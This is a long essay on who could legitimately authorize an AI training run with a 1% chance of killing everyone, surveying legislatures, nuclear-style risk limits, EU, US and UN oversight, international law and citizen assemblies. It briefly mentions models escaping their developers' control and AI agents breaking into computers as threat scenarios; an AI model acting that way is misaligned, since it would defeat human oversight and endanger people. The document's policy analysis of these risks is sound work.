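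Congress can forbid a dangerous run, but the run can go ahead without a vote in Congress. A ban needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

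A president can also press legislators before they vote. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans. The bill cleared a committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

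Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary four months later, with 69.5% of the vote. Nobody can tell from that result how much people cared about his AI bill, but legislators do at least face voters. But the next election for Congress is in November 2028, and a developer could finish several large training runs by then. If Christiano's warning about the coming year is right, much of the danger will come before Americans can replace any careless representative in a general election.

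Congress does worst at representing the people at risk. The United States has about 340 million of the world's eight billion people, a little over 4%. Only about 240 million of them are adult citizens, so roughly 3% of the people at risk could have voted for or against its members. California, New York and Illinois together have about 72 million people, less than 1% of the world's population.

Suppose Congress did everything right, holding public hearings, learning the odds, and voting by a large majority to allow a run with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Only about 3.4 million of the 80 million expected deaths would be American. If members considered only their own constituents, they would weigh the run's benefits against less than a twentieth of the harm.

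## Can regulators or a government agency authorize it?

Legislatures rarely approve dangerous things one at a time. Congress, for example, passed the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids running a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence, and left a commission of experts to decide who gets one.

A law like that delegates authority to an agency, which can approve only what the legislature empowered it to approve. An inspector who passes a restaurant's kitchen can't give the owner permission to sell wine. A licence is therefore a form of general approval. Citizens' representatives approve a kind of act under certain conditions, and the agency decides which particular acts meet them.

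Thompson's account allows legislators to delegate this decision to an agency, as long as they understand what kind of act they are delegating. American courts have a similar requirement. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. That agency wanted to restrict companies, but the principle applies at least as well to an agency that wants to permit something. If an agency approved a 1% chance of killing everyone under a general product safety law, it would be approving something Congress never considered.

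### How much danger regulators accept

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, set safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. It wanted an average person living near a plant to have a chance of being promptly killed by a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their chance of dying in all other accidents combined. Americans' yearly chance of accidental death was about 1 in 2,000, so the goal was about 1 in 2 million a year. The Commission set a matching goal for cancer deaths and proposed that a large release of radiation should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation.

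Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first published its limits in 1988, after the inspector at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that it do so. It restated them for industry in general in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). If a company imposes a risk on members of the public "in the wider interest of society", HSE considers a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. In between, the company has to reduce the risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE also proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

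The run in the invented case has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The regulators' limits are yearly, so the comparison is based on one such run a year.

| Limit | Highest yearly chance | The 1% run exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|
| NRC goal: accident promptly kills a given neighbour | about 1 in 2 million | 20,000 times |
| NRC guideline: large release of radiation | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 times |
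| HSE: death of a member of the public, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 times |
| HSE: death of a member of the public, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| HSE: accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 50 times |

The last row makes the company look better than it should, because a run that went wrong would kill 160 million times as many people as the accident HSE had in mind. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never proposed such a figure, and nobody could show that a training run met it. But HSE did limit the likelihood of accidents that kill 50 people. California's law on advanced AI has almost the same threshold but sets no such limit.

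The company could reply that the comparison with nuclear power fails because AI developers are racing each other. If a utility decides not to build a reactor, nobody builds a more dangerous one in its place, whereas in the invented case refusing a 1% risk means accepting a 3% one. The Commission did compare alternatives in 1986, when it also set the goal that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than other practical ways of generating electricity. But it set separate goals for the risk to each plant's neighbours, which a plant couldn't meet just by being safer than coal. A legislature could let an AI regulator consider what a rival would do, but it would have to put that in the law, because citizens who approve safe training runs haven't approved runs that are only less dangerous than a rival's.

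Officials chose these numbers, not Congress or Parliament. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public, and British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", without specifying how much risk is acceptable. This is fairly easy to forgive, since the officials published the figures and set them so low that hardly any voter would find them reckless. Voters would probably be less accepting of an agency that settled on 1%.

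American regulators licensed dozens of reactors before 1986 without an agreed number for acceptable risk. Those licences still counted as permission, because a plant couldn't legally run without one.

### Testing, auditing and licensing

A doctor who measures a pilot's eyesight is testing him. An inspector who checks that the airline examines its pilots as often as its manual requires is auditing the airline. The aviation authority, not the doctor or the inspector, decides whether the pilot may fly, by giving him a licence or refusing one.

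Of the three, only licensing can authorize anything, because the company has to wait for a decision and the licensing body can refuse. Tests and audits can give that body the knowledge it needs, but without such a body, the company may use or ignore the results. This matters for AI because in 2026 governments did a lot of testing and encouraged a lot of auditing, but hardly any of them required a licence.

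The European Union comes closest to an exception. Since 2 August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has been able to examine general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later that month the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security and independent evaluations, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

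The Commission can therefore prohibit a model, but a developer doesn't need its permission. If the Commission doesn't object to a model, that may mean it thinks the model is safe, or that it hasn't looked. It can't look at everything. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employed nearly 3,000 in 2024. Power over the European market also does little about a company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only in its own offices.

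OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission endorsed it. Under its safety chapter, each company defines its own risk tiers, decides which are acceptable, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if its model stays within the acceptable tiers. The company must send its reasoning to the AI Office, which can object.

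So the company sets the acceptable level of risk and the Commission judges whether it did so properly. HSE, by contrast, published the limits itself and left companies to show that they met them. If the Commission read a company's limit and let it stand, that could still count as approval. But companies usually define their tiers by what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone make a biological weapon, so there may be no probability for the Commission to approve.

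### Governments that test but can't refuse

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models, often before release, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to stop its release. It depends on the cooperation of the companies and of the US government. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, and had dropped the request by October 2026.

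The American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in worse shape. According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, it has stopped publishing its safety assessments and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISSI gets about $10 million a year, roughly one eight-thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it went public.

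The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, has a more important role. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that sets up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with selected partners. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains that agencies develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and the NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold. Some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that has to approve new drugs before companies can sell them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. But the final text rules out using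 that part of the order to authorize mandatory licensing.

Several critics think the framework amounts to licensing anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The newsletter *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that this could happen because the government helps choose the partners who get early access, which makes taking part a commercial advantage, and because the benchmark is secret, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by talking to the government. The newsletter also acknowledges that the framework could become irrelevant if nothing forces companies to take part.

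If the critics are right that no big developer would now release a model against the NSA's wishes, the NSA could block a release, which the testing institutes can't do. It still couldn't authorize a catastrophic risk, because the order that gives it this role says it has no power to grant permission. The public also couldn't know what the NSA had agreed to. The administration finished the framework in August but hadn't released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) still couldn't tell in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Thompson and Gutmann let officials hide the details of a policy that citizens know about, but here officials hid the policy itself.

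There is also nobody to catch the NSA's mistakes, because its director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this as a concentration of power without outside validation. The benchmark is about cyberattacks, so a model could pass it and still be likely to escape its developer's control.

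On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary advice on that danger. They advise developers to limit what their AI agents can reach, have a way to shut them down, and start or resume a training run only if "senior leadership is satisfied with the risk levels", in the words of The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is sensible engineering advice, but it lets the executives who want to do the run decide how much risk is acceptable.

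### The accord and its auditor

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on auditing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports.

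The accord is one page long. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it doesn't name any auditors, set detailed standards for their work or put a federal agency in charge. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. A former official who negotiated binding agreements with foreign investors says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out both words. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and develop standards.

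Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is a good question. California began to answer it in autumn 2026, when it passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Crowell & Moring compare this process with the accord's requirement. It could make it harder for a company to hire a friendly auditor who lacks real credentials.

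Even an excellent auditor couldn't authorize the run in the invented case. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended. If the company intends to accept a 1% risk and its controls reliably keep the risk at 1%, an honest auditor would have to say that they do. Similarly, a financial auditor can confirm that a bank has recorded a reckless loan correctly without making the loan any less reckless. An auditor's refusal to sign is useful because it may embarrass a company into stopping, but the company can also carry on and look for another auditor.

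### What changed after the accord

Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the accord was still voluntary and that Congress had no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but such reviews would not necessarily require a company to wait for permission.

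The closest thing to a licence is a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review the models and could take another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing them.

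The bill has two gaps that matter for catastrophic risk. The NSA would check before release whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a developer could still start a dangerous training run or use the model internally without asking. The developer could also release the model if the NSA didn't finish its review in time. Planning offices sometimes use this rule, which is reasonable for minor building work. For a model that might kill people, it would let a company treat a staff shortage at the NSA as consent.

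Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a draft bill that Anthropic has sent to Congress. Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could block a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control would cause harm on the scale that California's law defines as catastrophic.

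This reverses the usual burden of proof in licensing. A company that wants to run a reactor has to convince the regulator that the reactor is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a judge that the model is dangerous, using evidence that would come largely from the developer and its evaluators. There are good reasons to make officials prove their case before they shut down a business, but the government's failure to stop a model doesn't mean it has approved the model.

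### Would an expert regulator be good enough?

Suppose Congress created an AI licensing agency, required its permission for every large training run, and set a maximum risk in law. The agency would meet the test about knowledge better than any other body considered so far. Its engineers could compare results from several companies, learn from accidents that a company would rather keep quiet, and spend months on a question that a senator could study for only an afternoon. The agency could also block a run without needing a majority, since the run would be illegal until the agency approved it.

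The usual worry is that an industry will capture its regulator. Regulators work closely with the companies they supervise, depend on them for information and often hope to work for them later. Governments sometimes add to the problem by having one agency both promote and regulate an industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and also licensed reactors. Critics thought this made it too lenient, and Congress voted to split it up in 1974. After the Fukushima disaster, a Japanese parliamentary commission blamed similarly close ties between the regulators and the plant's owner.

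The American government seems to be repeating the mistake with AI. Crowell & Moring report that Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI and to report on the technology's dangers within 120 days. The first job gives it a reason to understate the dangers. As a partial remedy for the NSA's reviews, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that research centers already doing classified work for the Defense Department could assess the government's tests. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers' money. Government officials would still make the final decision.

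Dependence on companies' own evidence is harder to fix. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and the regulator didn't fully understand flight-control software that Boeing had made more powerful late in the process. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the fleet. They had a licensing system, decades of experience and a machine whose physics was well understood, but they found the fault only because the planes crashed.

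An AI regulator would have less evidence to work from than a nuclear regulator. Nat Purser, of an institute that campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks, because thousands of valves have been in service for decades, and use that to calculate how often several safety systems would fail together. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model turns against its developer. An honest agency with a risk limit of one in a million would therefore have to refuse every run that it thought might lead to catastrophe. If it approved such runs anyway, it would be relying on guesses, probably the applicant's.

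A licence would therefore be worth much less as authorization while the estimates remain this poor. That isn't an argument against having the agency, since part of a regulator's job is to refuse when nobody can show that something is safe.

Like central bankers, regulators answer to voters only indirectly, through the legislature, although courts can also overturn their decisions. This is probably enough accountability for reactors, because the officials who licensed a bad plant will usually still be available to answer to an inquiry.

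Nuclear regulation helps least with the test about speaking for the people at risk. Most people who live near an American reactor are Americans, so Congress had some standing to decide on their behalf how much danger they should accept, and the Commission got its standing from Congress. An AI licensing agency in Washington would get its standing from the same Congress, which represents about 4% of the people a training run could kill. The European Commission would do only slightly better, since the EU has roughly 450 million people, or under 6%. An agency can't receive more authority than the legislature has, so the farmer in Kenya would have the same complaint against a licensed run as against one that Congress approved itself.

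## Can anyone speak for people outside the country that decides?

Even a perfectly democratic decision in Washington would leave out most of the people at risk, including the farmer in Kenya. Americans would see the problem at once if the countries were reversed. If Kenya's parliament, after months of honest debate, approved a training run in Nairobi with a 1% chance of killing everyone on earth, voters in Ohio wouldn't think they had been consulted.

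### Who should get a vote?

The all-affected principle is one way to explain the Ohioans' complaint. Warren (2017) states the intuition in *The All Affected Interests Principle*: "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life." He adds that the principle often conflicts with the standard view of who belongs in a democracy. In practice, that view gives the vote to a state's own citizens.

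In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle is circular. We can't list the people a decision affects until we know what the decision is, and we can't know that until the right people have voted. If Congress allows a training run, the farmer had a claim to a vote all along, but if Congress forbids it, the run never affects her and she seems to have had no claim. Goodin proposed including everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which gives nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. Where that is impractical, he thought countries should at least limit what they do to outsiders, or compensate them.

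Many people would take this as proof that the principle is wrong. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks they should vote on it, because whom she marries is hers to decide. So being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. The example doesn't help an AI company much, since the company has no such right to decide whether the farmer lives.

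The main rival, often called the all-subjected principle, gives a vote only to people who must obey a state's laws. The state forces them to obey, so it owes them a share in writing those laws. Goodin pointed out that even this principle includes some foreigners, because countries apply some of their laws abroad. But a law that permits a training run in Texas doesn't require the farmer to do anything, so on this view Congress owes her no vote.

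That still doesn't mean Congress may endanger her. The rival principle covers who belongs in an electorate, but leaves open what the electorate may do to everyone else. French voters can set French taxes without asking Belgians, but they can't vote to pump their sewage into Belgium. Someone who accepts the rival principle can deny the farmer a vote and still think that American voters have no right to gamble with her life. The two principles conflict on nearly every ordinary law, but they have much the same implication for a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans must either include her in the decision or keep the danger away from her.

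Supporters of the all-affected principle also disagree about how much say each person should get. Tännsjö explains in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that some want everyone affected to have an equal chance of taking part, while others want influence in proportion to what each person has at stake. For extinction, the two views give nearly the same result, since almost everybody stands to lose the same thing. The benefits of AI are less evenly spread, because a cancer patient who hopes for an AI-designed drug may have more to gain than a healthy neighbour.

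### What countries owe each other

Hardly any country lets foreigners vote in its national elections, so people abroad depend on their own governments to object for them. The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the United Nations, wrote 19 articles on how governments should handle dangerous activities that could harm people in other countries. They apply to probable harm and also to "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" (Centre for International Law, *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2001). A training run with a 1% chance of catastrophe seems to fit that description. But the harm has to come from the activity's physical consequences, and a lawyer could argue that a building full of computers sends nothing physical across a border, though that argument would seem weak if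 the result were a pandemic.

Under the articles, the activity needs the government's permission, which must be based on an assessment of the danger to other countries. If the assessment shows a risk, the government has to notify the countries likely to suffer, send them the technical information it has, and wait up to six months for their replies before deciding. Any of them can then ask for consultations. The governments are also supposed to tell the people in danger about the risk and find out their views.

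In the invented case, this would mean sending the company's 1% estimate to every other government and waiting six months. The US government can't currently take even the first step, because American law doesn't require a company to get permission for a training run. If it did, the company would probably cite another of the articles, which lets a government withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its security.

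A government that followed every step still wouldn't need any other country's agreement. If the consultations fail, it can approve the activity anyway, as long as it takes the other countries' interests into account. The Commission's reason was that otherwise each of those countries would have a veto. It was following a 1957 decision in which an arbitration tribunal ruled that France could divert the waters of Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, without Spain's consent. That was sensible because France was going to return the same amount of water before the river reached Spain, but nobody could make a similar arrangement for a training run that ended in catastrophe.

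The articles aren't a treaty either. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. Some of the underlying duties still bind countries. In 2010, for example, the International Court of Justice held that a country must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that could do significant damage across a border. But the court didn't hold that the neighbouring country must agree to the project.

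### Can a government consent for its people?

Suppose the law were much stronger and required a country to get the agreement of all 192 other members of the United Nations. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, estimated in its 2025 report that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. International law generally lets whoever controls a country sign on its behalf. On Thompson's account, officials can act in citizens' name because citizens lent them their power. A dictator's subjects never lent him theirs, so his signature doesn't make them share responsibility for the run. He might also sell his signature, since a rich country that wanted to go ahead could offer poor ones aid or a share of the computing power in return for their agreement.

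Elected governments can also fail to speak for their own people. In the early 1950s Robert Menzies, Australia's prime minister, agreed without consulting his cabinet to let Britain test its first atomic bomb in Australia. Britain later tested more bombs at Maralinga, on land that Aboriginal people had to leave. Australia had consented under international law, but nobody asked the Aboriginal people for permission, and few of them could vote in federal elections at the time.

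Undemocratic governments should be heard too, since most of the world would otherwise have nobody to object for it. A dictator's objection should count for more than his permission, because refusing leaves his people as safe as they were, although they may lose some benefits, while agreeing exposes them to a danger they never accepted. Requiring every government's agreement could therefore protect people whose governments don't represent them, but those governments' agreement would be weak evidence that those people had authorized the risk.

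### The nuclear tests

Countries have endangered foreigners for the sake of their own security before, and some of those foreigners objected. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) carried out all but about a dozen of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests, counting Soviet tests as Russia's.

In February 1946 the American military governor of the Marshall Islands met the people of Bikini Atoll and asked them to leave, for the good of mankind, so that the United States could test atomic bombs there. Their leader, Juda, agreed. Washington had already chosen Bikini, so he probably couldn't have refused. The 167 islanders expected to come back. They first moved to an atoll that couldn't feed them, and most of their descendants still live away from Bikini.

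The United Nations put the Marshall Islands in American trusteeship in 1947, which allowed the Marshallese to petition the UN. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded there with about two and a half times the force its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would stay inert. Fallout covered inhabited atolls to the east, and the Americans took two days or more to evacuate their residents. In April the Marshallese petitioned the UN to stop the tests, or at least to insist on better precautions. The UN's Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and the United States went on testing in the islands until 1958, conducting 67 tests there in all.

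Decades later, a claims tribunal created under an agreement between the two governments awarded more than $2 billion in compensation, but the fund behind it started with $150 million, so most of the awards remain unpaid. Goodin's second-best arrangement, in which a country compensates the outsiders it harms, works only if the country actually pays.

Australia and New Zealand were in a stronger position when they sued France in May 1973. France had been exploding nuclear bombs in the air over its Polynesian territory since 1966, and winds carried traces of fallout across the Pacific. The doses in Australia were very small, but Australia's main argument didn't depend on their size. It claimed a right to decide whether its people should be exposed to radiation from another country's bombs, which is almost exactly the farmer's complaint.

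The International Court of Justice never decided whether Australia had such a right. In June 1973 it ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia or New Zealand while the case continued. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, sent nobody to the hearings, and set off more bombs that summer and the next. New Zealand sent two frigates, with a cabinet minister aboard, to the edge of the test zone. During 1974 French leaders announced that they would move the tests underground. In December the court held that these public promises bound France, so there was nothing left to decide. France kept testing under the atolls until 1996.

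The French Polynesians, who lived closest to the explosions, were French citizens who could vote in French elections, but they were so few that their votes made little difference. A vote doesn't protect a small group from a majority that lives far from the danger, and a world vote on AI wouldn't protect a small country either.

The objectors had more success outside the courts. The 1954 explosion had also contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing that April. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. Protest was only part of the reason, and being able to keep testing underground made it easier for them to agree. By contrast, an AI developer has no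 obvious way to move a dangerous training run somewhere it can't hurt anyone.

The three governments negotiated that treaty in under two weeks, without asking the rest of the world, and hardly anyone thinks they exceeded their authority. They were giving up a dangerous practice that they had no clear right to impose on other people. If they had agreed to keep testing in the air, their agreement would not have carried the same authority over anyone else.

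### The United Nations and AI

The UN has so far done more to inform governments about AI than to make decisions about it. In 2025, the General Assembly created a panel of 40 independent scientists. The panel's first findings, reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), include the problem that policymakers need evidence to act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

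A government judging another country's training run would need a body like this, since most governments have no AI experts to spare. But the scientists can't also decide how much risk is acceptable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that scientific advice to governments needs both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence, and that institutions wither without a balance between the two. A panel that told countries whether to accept a 1% chance of extinction would soon have trouble keeping either.

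The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, brought in more governments. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a debate about AI before, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. That is better than leaving the subject to the few countries that build the models, but the governments there had nothing to vote on.

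The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every member. On 23 September 2026 it heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sam Altman told it that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complains that Yoshua Bengio was the only invited speaker from outside the industry. Apart from the members' representatives, nobody from the global South spoke.

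A Council vote to allow a dangerous run would be the closest current law comes to worldwide approval, but only 15 governments would decide, and Kenya isn't one of them this year. The Council is less able to refuse a run, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China, are both permanent members, so the Council can't stop a run by either country without that country's agreement. The American government doesn't agree. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator at the meeting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), and President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

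Other governments have asked for more. Finland and Norway proposed compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed their call (Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). That month Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments there to agree within a year on a framework for managing the risks (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His envoy had already said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

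Mottley asked for something more definite. The Berliner Zeitung reports that she wants countries like Barbados to insist on an off switch when they buy AI systems. That would give them a real power to refuse, and a buyer representing enough customers might get it. But the switch would cover only the systems a country uses, so Barbados could not use it if a company in Texas lost control of a model that Barbados had never bought.

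### Washington and Beijing

The 1963 treaty suggests a shorter route. If the countries able to build the most dangerous systems agreed not to, everyone else would be safer, whether or not anyone had consulted them. After their leaders met in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the two statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

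The channel may cover less than its announcement suggests. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Both governments would first need laws that make their own companies report such incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling each other about them. The Commission's articles require a warning before a government approves a dangerous activity, whereas this channel would carry one after something had gone wrong.

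Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the US and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). None of these steps limits what a company may do in a training run.

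A real limit would remove much of the race argument, because a company couldn't claim that its rival would go ahead regardless. A joint permission is different. The United States and China have about 1.75 billion people between them, a little over a fifth of the world, and most of those are Chinese citizens who can't vote their leaders out. If the two governments agreed that each could run a 1% risk, they would settle a quarrel between themselves, but the farmer would have a complaint against both.

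### Asking people directly

If governments speak so badly for their people, someone could ask the people directly. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, complains that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. In *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quotes Harris and calls for a public vote, but admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper".

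Writing the ballot question may be the easier part, since it could give the same facts as a fair survey question. Counting the votes is also possible in principle. India registered about 968 million voters for its 2024 election and counted roughly 640 million votes. But someone would have to run a fair campaign and an honest count in countries that don't allow them for their own elections, and a government that preferred to continue its AI program could ignore the result.

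A sample would be far cheaper. If organizers drew 1,000 people at random from the whole world, about 42 would be American and seven Kenyan. Their answers would usually come within about three percentage points of what everyone would have said, so a global assembly doesn't have to be very large.

Organizers have tried versions of this. In 2021 the Global Assembly on climate chose 100 people through a lottery that first picked points on a map, with densely populated places more likely to be picked. The members spent 68 hours in online discussion over several weeks and sent that year's UN climate conference a declaration that no government had to act on.

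In 2023 Meta held a consultation on AI with researchers at Stanford University, who recruited 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading briefing material, discussing it in small groups by video and questioning experts. The consultation was about how chatbots should behave, Meta helped to set the agenda, and the results did not bind the company. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs a broader series called Global Dialogues, in which roughly a thousand people from more than 60 countries answer questions about AI and vote on each other's replies. The results of that series are not binding either.

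These exercises are worth more than their lack of power suggests, because expert opinion about acceptable risk isn't neutral. In *Democratising Risk*, a study of the ideas that have shaped research on human extinction, Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early definition of an existential risk covers a failure to reach technological maturity. On that definition, a billion fair and sustainable years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction through nuclear war would be. Someone who accepts this has a reason to run a considerable risk of extinction to avoid a future that many people would be happy to live in.

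Cremer and Kemp think this outlook is rare among the world's population, and they recommend deliberation with a much wider range of people. They admit that a view's popularity doesn't show whether it is right. An assembly could be wrong about extinction as easily as a philosopher could, but the members of a well-chosen assembly would at least weigh the danger by values that the people at risk hold.

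An accurate sample of the world's people can't by itself authorize a risk, any more than an opinion poll can. Twelve jurors chosen by lot can send a stranger to prison because the law gives them that power, and a world assembly would need legal power too. Governments could provide it by signing a treaty that forbade any training run above a certain risk unless the assembly approved it. The assembly would speak for the people bearing the risk better than Congress or the Security Council does, and its members could spend weeks learning the evidence and could refuse approval. They would be hard to hold to account once they had gone home, although they would be living with the danger they had approved.

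No government has proposed such a treaty, and only governments could make one. It would also leave out everyone too young to take part and everyone not yet born.

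## What could stand in for consent that cannot be given?

A two-year-old cannot consent to a training run, and neither can someone who will be born in 2060. If a company needs consent from everyone the run might kill, it will never get it. But most large-scale activities could not meet that requirement either, so either it is too strict or something else can sometimes take the place of consent.

### Does the demand prove too much?

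The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that consent in medicine lets a single patient with no expertise veto some procedures. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argued that people who plan roads or factories can't use the same rule. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, doctors deal with patients one at a time, while planners have to deal with everyone affected as a group. His dilemma is that a veto for everyone would stop nearly every large project, but anything less isn't informed consent. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals among eight billion people, and any one of them would block the project.

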